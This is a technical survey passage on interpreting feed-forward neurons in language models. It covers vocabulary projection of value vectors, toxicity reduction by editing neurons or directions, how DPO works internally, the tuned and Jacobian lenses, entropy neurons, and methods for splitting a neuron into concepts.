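Geva and colleagues used value vectors to make a 24-layer GPT-2 less toxic. They reasoned that if feed-forward layers work mainly by promotion, promoting harmless words should make toxic ones less likely. They set the coefficients of ten value vectors to 3, which they describe as relatively high, and had the model continue 1,225 prompts that tend to produce very toxic text. Perspective API, an automatic grader, scored each 20-token continuation, and they counted a score above 0.5 as toxic.

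They ran the experiment once with the ten hand-picked vectors and once with the ten selected by automatic grading. They compared both with self-debiasing, which lowers the probability of words that become more likely when the prompt encourages toxicity, and with a filter that blocks a list of words.

| Method | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 58.5% | 21.7 |
| Ten hand-picked vectors | 30.8% | 25.3 |
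| Ten automatically graded vectors | 52.7% | 23.8 |
| Self-debiasing | 37.2% | 23.9 |
| Word filter | 46.9% | not reported |

The hand-picked vectors cut the share of toxic continuations by 47%, and choosing them took less than five minutes. However, they raised perplexity by 17%, compared with 10% for both the graded vectors and self-debiasing. Each method ran at only one strength, so we can't tell from the table which would reduce toxicity most at the same perplexity.

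The graded vectors are a rough control. They show that clamping just any ten vectors with harmless tokens at 3 is not enough, so the content of the hand-picked lists probably matters. But the two groups may differ in layer and length, and perplexity rose less with the graded vectors, which suggests that they changed the model less overall. A better comparison would use ten random vectors from the same layers as the hand-picked ones, scaled to raise perplexity to 25.3.

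The experiment also measures a side effect of promotion rather than promotion itself. If the ten vectors promote words like "thank" and "safe", those words should become more common in the continuations, but Geva and colleagues don't report whether they did. The experiment holds the coefficients at 3 for every token, whereas a neuron is normally strongly active only on some inputs. The result is good evidence that these vectors can steer the model, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 normally uses them to avoid toxic language.

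### Toxic vectors and preference training

Lee and colleagues looked for value vectors that promote toxic language. They trained a probe on GPT-2 medium's last-layer states, using 561,808 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then ranked the model's 98,304 value vectors by cosine similarity to the probe and kept the top 128. Many had token lists full of swear words or insults. One in layer 12, for example, promoted "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

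To test the vectors, they subtracted one at a time from the last layer's state while the model continued 1,199 toxic openings. They scaled the vectors so that perplexity would be about the same as after preference training, which makes this comparison fairer than the previous experiment's.

| Change to GPT-2 medium | Average toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Subtract the probe | 0.245 | 23.56 |
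| Subtract one value vector (layer 19, neuron 770) | 0.305 | 23.30 |
| Preference training | 0.208 | 23.34 |

Subtracting a single value vector reduced toxicity by about a third. After the word "Holy", the model's most likely continuation changed from a swear word to "Cow". But this intervention tests the vector's direction more than the neuron, because it subtracts the same amount everywhere, even where the neuron is inactive, and acts after almost all the other layers have finished. Setting the neuron's coefficient to zero would test how much the neuron itself contributes.

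The preference training used direct preference optimization (DPO), which shows a model pairs of continuations and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Lee and colleagues used pairs in which the non-toxic continuation was preferred to the toxic one. After training, every value vector, including the toxic ones, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, but the average coefficients of the toxic vectors had fallen. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO leaves the vectors in place and shifts the residual stream away from the states that activate them. They also reversed the training's effect by making a small change to a few of the neurons with toxic value vectors.

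A value vector can therefore keep its static scores while the model largely stops using it. A search by projection would give nearly the same list before and after training, even though the model's behaviour has changed a lot.

### How much the toxic vectors explain

The fall in the coefficients may not have caused the fall in toxicity, since many other neurons changed at the same time. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), including Lee, tested this in four models. In each original model, they set the coefficients of the 256 most toxic value vectors to their average values after DPO and left the other neurons alone. If DPO worked mainly through these vectors, toxicity should have fallen almost as far as it did after training.

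| Average toxicity | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| New coefficients for 256 toxic vectors | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Share of DPO's effect | 23.9% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 16.5% |

The toxic vectors explain less than a quarter of the effect in GPT-2 medium, the model that Lee and colleagues studied, and very little in Llama and Gemma. Yang and colleagues also tried keeping only vectors with at least one toxic word among their top ten tokens. This left 59 vectors in GPT-2 medium but only 3 to 14 in the other models, where they explained less than 2% of the effect.

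The rest seems to come from small changes in very many neurons. Yang and colleagues sorted neurons into four groups by whether the value vector pointed towards or away from the toxicity probe and whether the average coefficient was positive or negative. From each group, they selected the neurons whose contribution in the toxic direction had fallen after DPO. Giving all of these neurons their post-DPO coefficients reduced toxicity about as much as DPO did, or more, to 0.139 in GPT-2 medium, 0.278 in Llama, 0.260 in Gemma and 0.138 in Mistral.

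This result is less surprising than it sounds because the selection includes more than half of each model's neurons (239,460 of 458,752 in Llama, for example). The selection also uses the outcome of training and leaves out every neuron that moved in the opposite direction. The result is good evidence that the effect is spread across many neurons, but it doesn't identify a compact mechanism.

Many small contributions can together outweigh a few larger ones. For example, if 256 toxic vectors each reduce the state's component in the toxic direction by 0.02, and 50,000 other neurons each reduce it by 0.0004, the totals are about 5 and 20, although no neuron in the larger group would pass a reasonable cut-off. Many of these neurons also contribute through negative coefficients. In GPT-2 medium, about 87% of neurons, or tens of thousands, had tiny negative average coefficients on the test prompts.

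Yang and colleagues then imitated DPO by making small changes to many coefficients directly. They used the pattern they had found, without further training or coefficients from the model after DPO. In one version, the target direction was the average vector of five toxic words minus the average of "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome". They adjusted the coefficients of 55% of the neurons by 1%, up or down depending on the signs of the coefficient and of the value vector's alignment. Toxicity fell to 0.318 in Llama and to between 0.239 and 0.282 in the other three models. So even a crude target made from ten words provides useful information about many neurons, although the highest-ranked neurons alone explain little.

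The experiments also show that perplexity alone isn't enough to evaluate an intervention. Giving the four groups their new coefficients left perplexity almost unchanged in every model. But when the models continued 2,000 Wikipedia sentences, the F1 score, which measured overlap with the real continuations, fell from 0.193 to 0.170 in GPT-2 medium and from 0.225 to 0.207 in Llama. After DPO, F1 was 0.195 in GPT-2 medium and 0.221 in Llama.

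These results are consistent with the finding that a toxic vector can push the model towards toxic text. The percentages measure how much of DPO's effect passes through the selected vectors, and a model could use a vector to produce toxic text even if DPO reduced toxicity by other means. To measure how much the original model depends on the vectors, researchers have to remove them.

### Removing vectors and removing directions

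Duan and colleagues did this in GPT-2 medium and Qwen3-0.6B. Setting the coefficients of the 500 most toxic vectors to zero lowered average toxicity by only 0.08 in GPT-2 and 0.04 in Qwen3. Yet multiplying the positive coefficients of toxic vectors by ten made Qwen3 much more toxic. A researcher who had only amplified the vectors would have greatly overestimated their importance, especially since a tenfold increase probably pushes the coefficients well outside their natural range.

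Duan and colleagues explain the small effect of removal by the ability of other value vectors to combine into the same toxic directions. Their remedy is to remove the directions themselves. If *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on are perpendicular toxic directions of length 1, each value vector becomes

*v* − (*u*₁ · *v*)*u*₁ − (*u*₂ · *v*)*u*₂ − …

For example, removing the direction (1, 0) changes the value vector (3, 4) to (0, 4). Every neuron stays active, but none can add anything along the removed directions. This also removes the many small contributions that a ranking of neurons would miss.

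They tested the method on newer models and compared it with removing the same number of random directions, perpendicular to the toxic ones.

| | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, original | 0.469 | 0.427 | 0.424 |
| Toxicity, toxic directions removed | 0.214 | 0.245 | 0.228 |
| Toxicity, random directions removed | 0.473 | 0.413 | 0.414 |
| Perplexity, original | 9.67 | 9.71 | 15.76 |
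| Perplexity, toxic directions removed | 10.14 | 11.16 | 17.37 |
| Perplexity, random directions removed | 10.32 | 12.57 | 17.57 |

Removing the random control directions damaged the models' predictions slightly more than removing the toxic ones but hardly changed toxicity, so general damage can't explain why removing the toxic directions reduced it. Duan and colleagues still use vocabulary projection, since they decide which directions count as toxic by looking at each direction's top tokens, but they no longer assume that a short list of neurons holds most of the concept.

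### Scoring every neuron by removal

Projection is useful even if removal is the better test, because removing every neuron in turn takes far more computation. GPT-2 Large has 36 × 5,120 = 184,320 feed-forward neurons, and running the model on one token takes roughly 774 million multiplications. Testing every neuron on 2,000 sentences of 25 tokens would take about 7 × 10¹⁸ multiplications, or about 40 hours on a graphics card that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second. Ranking the same neurons by their static scores for one token takes only about 236 million multiplications.

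*NEAT* reduces the computation needed to test neurons by removal. It replaces the example sentences with their average last-layer state and feeds this one vector into the model as if it were an input token. For each neuron, it computes the layer's output with and without the neuron, then applies the final normalization and output vocabulary matrix directly to both outputs. The neuron's score is the total absolute change in the log probabilities of a list of target words. For *n* neurons and *m* example sentences, the number of calculations falls from *n* × *m* to *n*.

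The shortcut makes the method similar to vocabulary projection. Each layer's output goes directly to the final step, so the score leaves out the effects of later layers. Apart from the normalization, removing a neuron with coefficient *m* changes each token's logit by *m* times the neuron's static score for that token. *NEAT* therefore combines static scores with a coefficient and the competition between tokens in the softmax. Both are improvements over projection alone, which can rank a neuron highly even if it is never active. But the coefficient is computed by giving the model an average of last-layer states, an input that does not normally occur, so it may differ from the neuron's coefficient on real text.

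Taking absolute values also discards the sign, so a neuron that suppresses hateful words gets the same score as one that promotes them equally strongly. A neuron that affects all tokens can score highly for any concept.

The paper's test on hate speech may show this problem. With the ten highest-scoring neurons switched off, GPT-2 Large gave the correct last token of ten hateful sentences an average probability of about 0.000005. A uniform guess over the 50,257 tokens would give it 0.00002. A model that does worse than a uniform guess has probably lost more than its knowledge of hate speech. Testing neutral sentences would have shown whether it had, but the main experiment includes none.

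A second experiment, on gender, has a better control. Each neuron's score is its effect on words for one gender minus its effect on words for the other. The researchers gave the model short biographies and checked whether masculine or feminine words were more likely to come next.

| Neurons removed | Correct on men's biographies | Correct on women's biographies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 95.1% |
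| 1 "male" neuron | 69.2% | 98.6% |
| 11 "male" neurons | 5.0% | 99.2% |
| 1 "female" neuron | 97.6% | 13.9% |
| 11 "female" neurons | 96.5% | 2.9% |

The effect is large and specific to one gender, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. Without these neurons, the model predicts the other gender almost every time, which fits the idea that they promote masculine or feminine words. The experiment doesn't compare its selection with a ranking by static scores alone, so we can't tell whether projection would have found the same neurons with less computation.

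A researcher can combine the two approaches by using projection to choose 100 candidates, then removing each one while running the whole model on real text. For GPT-2 Large and the 2,000 sentences above, this would take just over a minute, compared with 40 hours for testing every neuron. The shortlist will miss neurons that affect the concept only through later layers, since their static scores can be close to zero. Testing a few hundred randomly chosen neurons outside the shortlist the same way gives an estimate of how common such neurons are.

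## Where a high score misleads

A static score leaves out when a neuron is active and what later layers do with its value vector. A neuron can therefore score highly for " coffee" but hardly affect how often the model writes the word, or score close to zero and strongly affect it.

### Early layers and the output vocabulary

The formula for a neuron's direct effect is equally exact in early and late layers, but an early neuron's output vector may matter mainly as input to later layers, which can respond to directions that have little to do with the unembedding vectors. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) describes projection as treating all layers as if they shared one coordinate system, which works near the output but often fails earlier.

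Suppose " coffee" has the unembedding vector (0, 1), and the later layers treat the first entry of the state as a sign that the text is about hot drinks. Whatever number they find there, they add three times that number to the second entry. Two early neurons then compare as follows, with a coefficient of 1:

| Value vector | Static score for " coffee" | Actual change in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 3 |
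| (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The static scores rank these neurons in the wrong order.

In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) projected each layer's output onto the vocabulary and measured the angle between the resulting scores and the model's final logits, using 12-layer models with 125 million parameters. An angle of 90 degrees means the two are unrelated. Feed-forward outputs stayed near 85 degrees (a cosine similarity of about 0.09) through most of the model, then turned towards the final logits over the last four layers and reached about 55 degrees (about 0.57).

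A vector from an early layer may still be readable even if its angle is large, since Geva and colleagues' annotators found themes even in layers whose top tokens almost never matched the next word.

Oskin argues that the mismatch is useful to the model. Attention averages vectors from different positions, and if those vectors already contained predictions, averaging would blur the predictions together. To test this, he rotated the vectors that attention averages by 10 degrees towards the output vocabulary's directions. This damaged the model's predictions 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. When each position kept its own rotated vector, without averaging, the ratio fell to 1.05. If this explanation is right, better training is unlikely to remove the mismatch.

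Because of the mismatch, few early-layer neurons score high in a search, and many early-layer token lists are meaningless. So if no early neurons rank near the top, that is only weak evidence that the early layers do nothing for the concept.

### Translating a vector before projecting it

One remedy is to translate early vectors into the form that they take at the end of the model. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns a separate translation for each layer:

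final state ≈ *Ah* + *b*

Here *h* is the state after the layer, *A* is a *d* by *d* matrix and *b* is a fixed vector. Training adjusts *A* and *b* until the translated states give predictions close to the model's own. To score a value vector, a researcher would project *Av* instead of *v*, leaving out *b* because it is the same whether or not the neuron fires.

A learned translation can rely on correlations. If texts with a "France" direction in their early states often lead to "Paris", the translation may connect the two even if the model computes "Paris" from something else. This is harmless for estimating the model's prediction from a complete state, but a problem for finding out what one neuron causes.

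The Jacobian lens avoids this by measuring the effect of small changes. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. In this case, each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final state changes when one number in an earlier state changes. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives the definition for layer ℓ as

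*J*_ℓ = average of ∂(final state at position *t*′) / ∂(state after layer ℓ at position *t*)

The average covers many prompts, all positions *t*, and all positions *t*′ from *t* onwards, so it includes a vector's influence on later tokens as well as on the next one. *U-Space* (2026) points out that ordinary projection amounts to replacing this matrix with the identity matrix, which assumes that the later layers do nothing.

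In the toy example, the rows of *J* are (1, 0) and (3, 1). Multiplying *J* by the value vector (1, 0) gives (1, 3), which scores 3 for " coffee". Multiplying *J* by (0, 0.5) leaves that vector unchanged. The new scores match the actual changes in the logit.

A ranking needs only one extra line, because moving the matrix from the value vector to the target gives the same number:

*e*_w · (*J*_ℓ*v*) = (*J*_ℓᵀ*e*_w) · *v*

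For each layer, the program multiplies the target direction by the transpose of that layer's matrix, then ranks the value vectors as before. As in ordinary projection, the target should include the gain. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses the same product in reverse, to rank all the tokens for a given internal direction. For Llama-2-7B, the matrices would hold about 537 million numbers, or roughly 1.1 GB at two bytes each. Estimating them requires running the model on a collection of texts and computing derivatives, so the search no longer depends on the weights alone.

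*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) notes that the Jacobian lens's matrix comes from the model's own computation, whereas the tuned lens's comes from a separate training objective. This makes the Jacobian lens the better choice for ranking neurons by their effects. But its matrix is an average of linear approximations. If a vector raises the score of " coffee" in recipes and lowers it in news reports, the average effect can be close to zero. Averaging only over positions where the neuron is active would help, but would require a separate calculation for each neuron. Derivatives also describe the effects of small changes, so the approximation may be inaccurate when a neuron with a high coefficient adds a large vector.

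The lens doesn't make scores reliable in the earliest layers either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that it is most informative from about 38% to 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a 32-layer model, the same range would leave out roughly the first 12 layers. Near the output, the lens has little left to translate, and after the last layer it ranks neurons exactly as ordinary projection does. The survey also notes that the lens works one token at a time, so a word like "photoperiodism", which a tokenizer may split into several pieces, is as hard to target as with ordinary projection.

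### Neurons that act through later layers

Oh and colleagues estimated how many neurons have a substantial direct effect on the next-token logits. They examined all 98,304 feed-forward neurons in each of three training runs of their 405-million-parameter model. They ran the model on 10 million tokens of text and, for each neuron, calculated how far it directly moved the logits at 42 of the 1,000 positions where it was most active.

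They compared this movement with the gap between the two highest logits and set the threshold at a quarter of that gap. If the top two tokens have logits of 12 and 10, the gap is 2, and a neuron passes if it moves a logit by at least 0.5. Language models then sorted the neurons into groups, using these measurements and descriptions of the texts that activated each neuron.

| Group | Share of neurons in each run |
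|---|---|
| Little direct effect; the neuron changes the activity of neurons in later layers | 71.0–71.9% |
| Direct effect above the cut | 8.1–8.3% |
| Weak direct effect, below the cut | 9.8–10.1% |
| Tied to numbers, dates, citations or non-Latin scripts, whatever the size of the effect | 7.4–7.9% |
| Unclear or not classified | 2.7–2.8% |

About one neuron in twelve falls into the second group, and five in six of those are in the last quarter of the layers. The group therefore includes about 27% of the neurons in the last six layers, but only about 2% of those in the first 18. Oh and colleagues conclude that vocabulary projection describes one neuron in twelve and that the other eleven work mainly through later layers.

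The figure of one in twelve depends on which neurons are counted and where the cut is set. Counting every neuron above the cut, including those tied to numbers or dates, gives 10.6%. Lowering the cut to 20% of the gap raises this to 16.8%, and raising it to 30% lowers it to 7.0%, so many neurons evidently lie close to the cut. The sorting into groups is fairly reliable, since a second language model agreed with it for about 92% of a sample.

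The cut also measures whether one neuron could help change the model's top token, which is different from whether it promotes a token. A neuron can pass by moving a logit by 0.05 when the top two logits are 0.2 apart, but it has to move one by 2 when they are 8 apart. A thousand neurons that each fall below the cut can together determine a prediction, as the experiments on toxicity and preference training suggest. For a neuron below the cut, the projection still gives its direct effect correctly, but that effect may be a minor part of what the neuron does.

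Applying these percentages to current models would be risky because the three runs share a design with 24 layers and ungated GELU neurons, and each used only about 8 billion tokens of educational web text. Current models are often many times larger, have gated layers and train on far more text. A single neuron in a wider and deeper model might well have less influence on the logits, but the census can't show this.

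The concentration in late layers is more likely to carry over to other models. Gerstner and Schütze looked for gated neurons in OLMo-7B that clearly promote or suppress a particular set of tokens, and took all their examples from the last layers because such neurons tend to appear there. Avrahamy and colleagues report that the high kurtosis of OLMo-2-7B's middle and last layers also appears in several other model families.

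A high score in layer 5 calls for more caution in a ranking than the same score in layer 30. The scores also leave out a neuron's indirect effect through later layers. To include it, a researcher can compute the derivative of the target token's logit with respect to every coefficient in the model, which takes one backward pass for each position tested. Multiplying each derivative by the neuron's coefficient estimates the total effect of removing that neuron. The estimate is rough for large changes, so the top-ranked neurons still need to be tested by actually removing them.

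### Cancellation by later layers

Later layers can also undo what a neuron adds. Oh and colleagues compared each neuron's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token with its total effect, which includes changes made by later layers. For the neurons with the strongest direct effects, about three quarters of that effect typically remained. These neurons are mostly in the last layers, where little computation is left.

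By contrast, less than a tenth of the direct effect typically survived for the 16 neurons in each layer whose value vectors are most strongly aligned with, or opposed to, the direction that activates them. In a separate experiment with eight-layer models, the researchers removed these neurons one layer at a time in three training runs. In 8 of the 24 cases, the direct effect and the total effect had opposite signs, so a projection would have predicted the wrong direction for the group's combined effect.

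One explanation for cancellation is that later layers correct earlier ones. Patrawala and colleagues proposed in 2025 that one layer promotes candidates and the next suppresses those that don't fit the text. In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) tested this idea in gated models. They first measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that neighbouring layers add, after removing each layer's average output and a few entries of the residual stream that are always large. In six models it averaged between −0.13 and −0.22, so each layer partly opposed the one before. In four others, including Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, it was only −0.03 to −0.05.

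They then replaced a layer's output with a random vector of the same length and ran the next layer. If the next layer were correcting errors in the output, it should have opposed the random vector much less than the real output. But in the models with clear cancellation, it opposed the real output only 1.17 to 1.26 times as strongly as the random vector. It also opposed the parts of the output that worsened the model's predictions and the parts that improved them almost equally.

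This is mostly a side effect of the activation function. Swish and GELU dip slightly below zero, so a neuron still has a small coefficient when its gate is closed (when the gate's dot product is negative). If the value vector points the same way as *w*_in, the neuron then subtracts some of the direction it responded to. These small subtractions add up, because 62% to 83% of gates are closed at a typical token.

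In Llama-3.2-1B, for each unit that a layer adds in some direction, the next feed-forward layer adds about 0.5 less in that direction than it otherwise would. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan set the negative activation values in that next layer to zero, this opposition disappeared, and the cosine similarity between the two layers' outputs rose from −0.22 to 0.03. This is strong evidence that the negative activations cause the opposition, at least in the small models where they made the change.

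Because this opposition is so general, it should affect rankings within a layer less than rankings across layers. Neurons in the same layer lose a similar share of their effect on average, so their order may stay the same. But the output of a neuron in layer 10 passes through many more layers than the output of one in layer 31, so equal static scores probably overstate the earlier neuron's effect. The opposition also depends somewhat on the token. In three models, directions for tokens that didn't fit the text met 4% to 14% more opposition than directions for tokens that did.

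To check whether a neuron's static score is a good guide, a researcher can measure the neuron's direct and total effects on the same texts. The direct effect is found by subtracting the neuron's vector from the final state and recalculating the logits. The total effect is found by setting the neuron's coefficient to zero and running the later layers again. If the two effects are close, the static score is a good guide for that neuron. If the total effect is much smaller than the direct effect, or has the opposite sign, later layers have changed the outcome.

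### Neurons that change the model's confidence

Some neurons matter although they score close to zero for every token. They add a vector in a direction that the output vocabulary matrix maps almost to zero. This lengthens the final state, so the final normalization divides by a larger number. All the logits move closer together, which spreads the probability more evenly across tokens. Researchers call these entropy neurons because entropy measures how even that spread is.

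Suppose a model has states with three entries and two tokens, " coffee" with the unembedding vector (1, 0, 0) and " tea" with (0, 1, 0). The final state is (3, 1, 0), and an entropy neuron adds (0, 0, 6). With RMSNorm and no gain, the results are:

| | Without the neuron | With the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean square of the state | 1.83 | 3.92 |
| Logit of " coffee" | 1.64 | 0.77 |
| Logit of " tea" | 0.55 | 0.26 |
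| Probability of " coffee" | 0.75 | 0.63 |

The neuron has a static score of exactly zero for both tokens, yet it lowers the probability of " coffee" by 12 percentage points. It can't change which token ranks first, because it divides all the logits by the same positive number, which keeps them in order. In repeated text, for example, such neurons make the model less confident that the repetition will continue.

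A related kind of neuron raises or lowers each token's logit in proportion to how common the token is, which moves the prediction towards or away from the overall token frequencies. The neuron's effect spreads over the whole vocabulary, so the top of its list shows little more than common or rare tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues acknowledge that any search for directions aligned with the vocabulary misses functions such as regulating confidence or keeping track of position.

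A researcher can find entropy neurons from the weights by dividing the spread of each value vector's centred scores by the vector's length. An unusually low ratio in a long vector means that most of the vector has little direct effect on the tokens' relative scores. To confirm the mechanism, the researcher removes the neuron twice, first letting the final normalization recalculate its divisor and then holding the divisor at its original value. If the effect largely disappears when the divisor is fixed, the neuron acts through the normalization. This matters for removal tests in general, because a neuron that lowers the probability of " coffee" may do so only by making every prediction less confident.

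### Several concepts in one value vector

A value vector can promote more than one concept, and its top tokens may show only the strongest concept or a mixture of several. Avrahamy and colleagues developed ROTATE to separate them. It searches for directions that are close to a neuron's vector and whose projections single out a few tokens. They call each of these directions a vocabulary channel.

To find a channel, the method reflects the neuron's vector *w* in a plane, which changes its direction but not its length:

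*c* = *w* − 2(*u* · *w*)*u* / (*u* · *u*)

The vector *u* determines the plane. It starts out random, and gradient descent then adjusts it to minimize

1 − cos(*w*, *c*) − *λ* log(1 + kurtosis of *c*'s token scores)

The kurtosis term favors directions in which a few tokens stand out. The cosine term keeps the direction close to the original vector. Without it, the method could drift to any token with an extreme score. The number *λ* sets the balance between the two terms.

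Repeating the search from new starting points mostly finds the same channel. ROTATE therefore masks the tokens that stand out in each channel, so they no longer count towards the kurtosis, and searches again. It does this 50 times for each vector. In a test with 20 rounds, the channels accounted for 78% of the original vector's length with masking and 19% without it.

A single label for neuron 9,005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it would miss at least half of its behaviour, because the tokens it promotes depend on the sign of its coefficient. The coefficient is positive on technical text about negation, such as comparison operators in code, and negative on phrases like "it wasn't until 1817". The method finds one channel of the neuron's value vector that promotes "negative" and "positive", and others that promote dashes and closing brackets. When the coefficient is negative, the neuron instead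 promotes the tokens in channels at the opposite end, which include "wasn't" and "didn't", "until" and its translations, and "wait".

Avrahamy and colleagues tested whether channels match what a neuron does. For each channel of a neuron's gate vector, a language model wrote a description, then wrote 40 texts that fitted it and 40 that did not. The channel passed if the fitting texts activated the neuron significantly more than the others. For comparison, they took the features most similar to the same gate vector from existing sparse autoencoders.

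| Share that passed | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE channels | 71% | 58% | 46% | 47% |
| Autoencoder features, described in the same way | 49% | 46% | 34% | 37% |
| Random baseline | 25% | 20% | 17% | 24% |

ROTATE did better than the autoencoders in all four layers, and it needs no text to find its channels. The comparison favours it somewhat, because the autoencoders learned to describe the model's states rather than the weights of single neurons. The scores also cover only gate vectors, so they don't measure how well the method describes value vectors.

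In a separate experiment, the researchers enlarged a value vector by a factor of up to 400 and substituted it for a token's starting vector in a prompt to repeat a word. Removing a channel from the vector made that channel's top tokens 87% to 90% less common in the model's output. Removing a different channel made those same tokens 14% to 24% more common on average, though with wide variation. The channels can evidently be separated, but a neuron never normally supplies the model's input, so the experiment doesn't show how the channels affect ordinary predictions.

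The reconstruction figures are weaker evidence than they look. The sum of a vector's 50 channels has a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the original vector. But the sum of 50 vectors that each had a similarity of 0.47 to the original and otherwise pointed in random directions would reach about 0.97. Channels can therefore produce a good reconstruction just by each being partly aligned with the original vector, whatever they mean.

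A simpler method takes a neuron's top 50 tokens as one concept, masks them, takes the next 50 as another, and so on. Avrahamy and colleagues tried this on 20 neurons in Gemma-2-2B. Only 10% of these groups passed the test, fewer than in the random baseline. When a language model had to choose which of five descriptions matched an activating text, it was right 4% of the time, although guessing would give 20%. ROTATE reached 55% to 60% on this five-way choice in the same layers.

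Reading further down the token list probably won't separate the concepts that a vector combines, because each slice of the list contains tokens with similar scores, which need not have similar meanings. If a vector combines drinks and music, a token's score is the sum of a contribution from each. The next 50 tokens are therefore likely to be another mixture of drink and music words, plus words that score fairly high by accident.

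ROTATE finds tokens much further down the list. In a sample of 20 gate vectors, 97% of the channels' top tokens were outside the original vector's top 200, and their median rank was about 122,000 out of 256,000. So the channels don't just reorder the original top tokens. But a median rank near the middle is a problem if value vectors behave the same way. When a neuron fires, each token's logit changes by the coefficient times the static score of the whole value vector, not of one channel. A token in the middle of the original list gets no more direct support than a typical token, even if it is at the top of a channel. Such a channel might describe something that later layers use, but it shouldn't count as evidence that the neuron directly promotes the token.

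ROTATE is more practical after a search than in place of one because decomposing many neurons is slow. On an H100 graphics card, decomposing all the neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B takes about 6.7 hours and the whole model takes more than 200, while a sample of 100 neurons takes less than half an hour. For each neuron on the shortlist, the researcher can look for a channel that matches the concept, then check that the channel's tokens also have high static scores in the neuron's original vector.

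### When the neuron fires

Two neurons can promote the same word in opposite circumstances. The value vector doesn't reveal the difference, but comparing it with the neuron's input vectors can. Gerstner and Schütze sort gated neurons into six types by two cosine similarities, one between the value vector and *w*_in and the other between the value vector and the gate vector. They count a similarity as large if it is beyond 0.5 in either direction. For the gate vector the sign makes no difference. Their examples come from OLMo-7B:

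| Type | Value vector and *w*_in | Value vector and gate vector | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Similar | Similar or opposite | Promotes "review" when the state already favours it |
| Conditional enrichment | Similar | Unrelated | Promotes "well" after "Oh," |
| Depletion | Opposite | Similar or opposite | Lowers "again" where "meanwhile" or "instead" follows |
| Conditional depletion | Opposite | Unrelated | Promotes "these" when the state favours "today" |
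| Proportional change | Unrelated | Similar or opposite | Promotes "when" if time words are likely and "when" is not |
| Orthogonal output | Unrelated | Unrelated | Promotes "there" after "here or" |

Conditional enrichment is by far the most common type among neurons whose value vector resembles an input vector. In Llama-3.2-3B it accounts for more than 80% of them, mostly in early and middle layers. These neurons are the easiest to interpret, since they promote roughly what they respond to. The examples are unusually clear because the researchers picked neurons whose value vectors strongly single out a few tokens.

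Depletion neurons mislead a search the most. Suppose " coffee" has the unembedding vector (1, 0), and a neuron has the value vector (1, 0) and a *w*_in of (−1, 0). The neuron's static score for " coffee" is 1. If the state is (3, 0), the model already favours " coffee", and the state's dot product with *w*_in is −3. With a gate dot product of 2, the neuron's coefficient is about −5.3. The neuron therefore lowers the " coffee" logit by about 5.3 when the word is already likely, even though it ranks high for that word.

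Even a neuron's type doesn't determine what it does on a given text. The neuron for "again" sometimes has a gate value just below zero, such as after "once", where "again" would fit. This reverses the neuron's effect, so it raises "again" a little. Gerstner and colleagues studied neurons of this kind, which they call weakening neurons, further in a 2026 paper. Dam and Gopalakrishnan report that Gerstner and colleagues found these neurons to have a strong effect when their gate values are negative. At those values, a weakening neuron adds to the direction that its weights seem designed to remove.

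A neuron's effect also depends on how strongly it fires. Oh and colleagues took the neurons with the largest direct effects and checked them at lower levels of activity. At the 99th percentile of a neuron's own activations, 31% of these neurons still moved the logits beyond the cutoff, compared with 1% at the median. A token list that describes a neuron well at its peak may therefore be a poor guide to its usual effect.

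A researcher can compute both cosine similarities for a whole shortlist in seconds. A strongly negative similarity between the value vector and *w*_in is a reason to check the neuron on text where the concept is already likely, but not to discard it. Among the most strongly coupled neurons in OLMo-1B, Oh and colleagues found 243 whose value vectors point against the direction that activates them. On average over the test texts, 85 of these clearly raised the logit of the correct next token, and 15 clearly lowered it.
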